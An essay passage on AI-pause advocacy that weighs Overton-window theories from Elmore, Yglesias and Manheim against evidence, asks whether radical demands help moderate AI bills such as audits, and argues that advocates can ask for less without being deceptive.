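Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, thinks people underestimate how far opinion can move because they forget how far it has already moved. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported same-sex marriage in 2000, and says many have since forgotten their discomfort. She thinks this is because people remember something like "I'm more progressive than average" instead of their actual opinions, then apply it to today's standards and conclude that they always agreed with the winning side.

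She applies this to a pause in AI development. When she began organising in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible and that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement. About three years later, she writes, the former senator Mitt Romney called it the country's most urgent priority.

The November 2026 exit poll suggests that attention to AI has risen. But Elmore notes that a pause already polled well in 2023, so attention may have changed more than opinion. Her evidence that people have forgotten their earlier views is her own memory, which is weak support because her theory holds that memory is unreliable. Researchers could test the theory by asking legislators what they thought about AI in 2023 and comparing the answers with their recorded statements.

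Even if the theory is true, a pause may not become acceptable. People remember same-sex marriage because it succeeded, but many other ideas that once seemed radical still seem radical. The theory is a better reason to doubt confident claims that something is politically impossible than to expect a pause to become acceptable.

### Is the Overton strategy an excuse for weak ideas?

Matthew Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, argued early in Biden's presidency that there was no evidence for the popular version of the Overton window, in which extreme demands make moderate ones more acceptable. He was writing about American politics in general. He thought the strategy was popular because it excuses sloppy thinking and saves people from arguing with their own side. For example, someone who wants a $15 minimum wage can avoid an unpleasant conversation with a colleague who demands $50 by deciding that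 the colleague is moving the window.

Yglesias was wrong that there was no evidence, because Simonovits had published experiments in 2017 that found small effects of the kind the strategy needs. Yglesias accepted that framing effects happen, as when Sanders made Biden's health plan look moderate. His objection to promoting ideas that don't make sense is harder to dismiss, because most of the experiments presented extreme policies without any opponent pointing out their flaws.

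He suggests asking whether the other side's extremists make its moderates look better to you. To him, Trump's rhetoric on immigration made the whole administration look cruel, and he notes that public support for immigration had reached a record high. The question is useful for a Democrat who hopes the superintelligence ban will win over Republicans. But immigration opinion also changed for other reasons, and people who already dislike a politician are the least likely to see his milder proposals as reasonable.

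Whether a radical demand seems to have worked can depend heavily on when it is judged, as with the slogan "defund the police." In 2020 the critic Emily VanDerWerff argued that demands to abolish the police were already producing results, and cited Minneapolis's pledge to dismantle its police department. By the time Yglesias wrote, that effort had collapsed and Democratic leaders were avoiding police reform. Neither outcome shows what would have happened without the slogan.

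Yglesias distinguishes the strategy from bargaining. The sponsor of a housing bill may accept a weaker version after hearing objections, but only because colleagues already agree that more housing is needed. This brings him closer to Soares, because if legislators must take a problem seriously before they bargain over solutions, convincing them that AI is dangerous matters more than placing an extreme bill next to a mild one.

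### Can anyone steer the window?

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (2026) doubts that advocates can predict how a radical proposal will affect acceptance of moderate ones well enough to plan around it. To move the window on purpose, an advocate would have to know how allies, opponents and journalists will react to a statement and to each other's reactions. Opponents also choose which interpretation to spread. In the discussion of Levin's post, for example, one user complained about Yudkowsky's talk of "nuking" data centres, although he had proposed airstrikes.

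Manheim also argues that people overrate such plans because they remember the few that seemed to work. His main example is the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. Many of its members played down the risk of extinction for years to seem respectable. When new AI systems suddenly made the subject famous, the movement's public position was vaguer than its private one. He concedes that this account also relies on hindsight, and that building credibility in those years probably helped.

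There is some evidence that advocates misjudge their effect. Activists in the pilot study for *The Activist's Dilemma* expected extreme protest to raise public support, but the experiments found that it lowered support for the activists. Events also seem to move the Overton window more than framing does. Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the incident had opened the window wide, but warned that this might not last. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* concludes that advocates should prepare plans for sudden openings, most plausibly after an AI disaster, because gradual coalition-building is unlikely to be enough.

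Soares thinks this overstates the role of events. He found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023 and believes that blunt advocates caused part of the later change. Nobody can tell from the record how much of the change came from events and how much from advocates. Advocates could produce better evidence by writing down, before a radical bill appears, how they expect particular legislators to react, then checking how often they were right.

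Manheim's doubts apply equally to someone who keeps quiet about a ban because it would hurt the audits bill, since that person is also predicting a chain of reactions. But Manheim allows that planning can work when the audience is well defined, there are few steps between action and result, and feedback is quick, and he is unsure how far his advice applies to legislative negotiation. A sponsor who knows the members of a committee and can ask them what they would accept is in a much better position to plan than a campaigner trying to change what the whole country considers reasonable.

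### Is it wrong to demand a ban one doesn't want?

Experiments can show how much being honest about a ban reduces the chance that audits pass, but not whether honesty is worth that loss. A finding that demanding a ban makes audits more likely to pass would not make it right for someone who opposes a ban to pretend to want one, and the opposite finding would not show that Sanders and Casar should hide their support for a ban.

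Soares and Manheim both recommend plain speech, and both argue mainly that it works. Soares reports that people accuse him of using this argument to avoid a painful choice between honesty and effectiveness. The accusation has some force, because anyone who defends plain speech only by its results should give it up if the results are bad. People who think deception is wrong in itself can recommend plain speech without evidence that it works.

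Moderates can be insincere too. One person who replied to Levin recommended that loud radicals make big demands while respectable insiders in Washington make small requests secretly designed to sabotage AI. A legislator who discovered this would have good reason to distrust later small requests, even an honest one for audits. No study has measured how much such a discovery would reduce trust.

Advocates can, however, ask for less than they want without being deceptive. An advocate who favours a ban can ask a House member to vote for audits, say that she would like to go further, and explain why. She can also decline to discuss the ban, which Manheim considers better than lying about it. But she can't honestly claim that audits would be enough if she believes they wouldn't.
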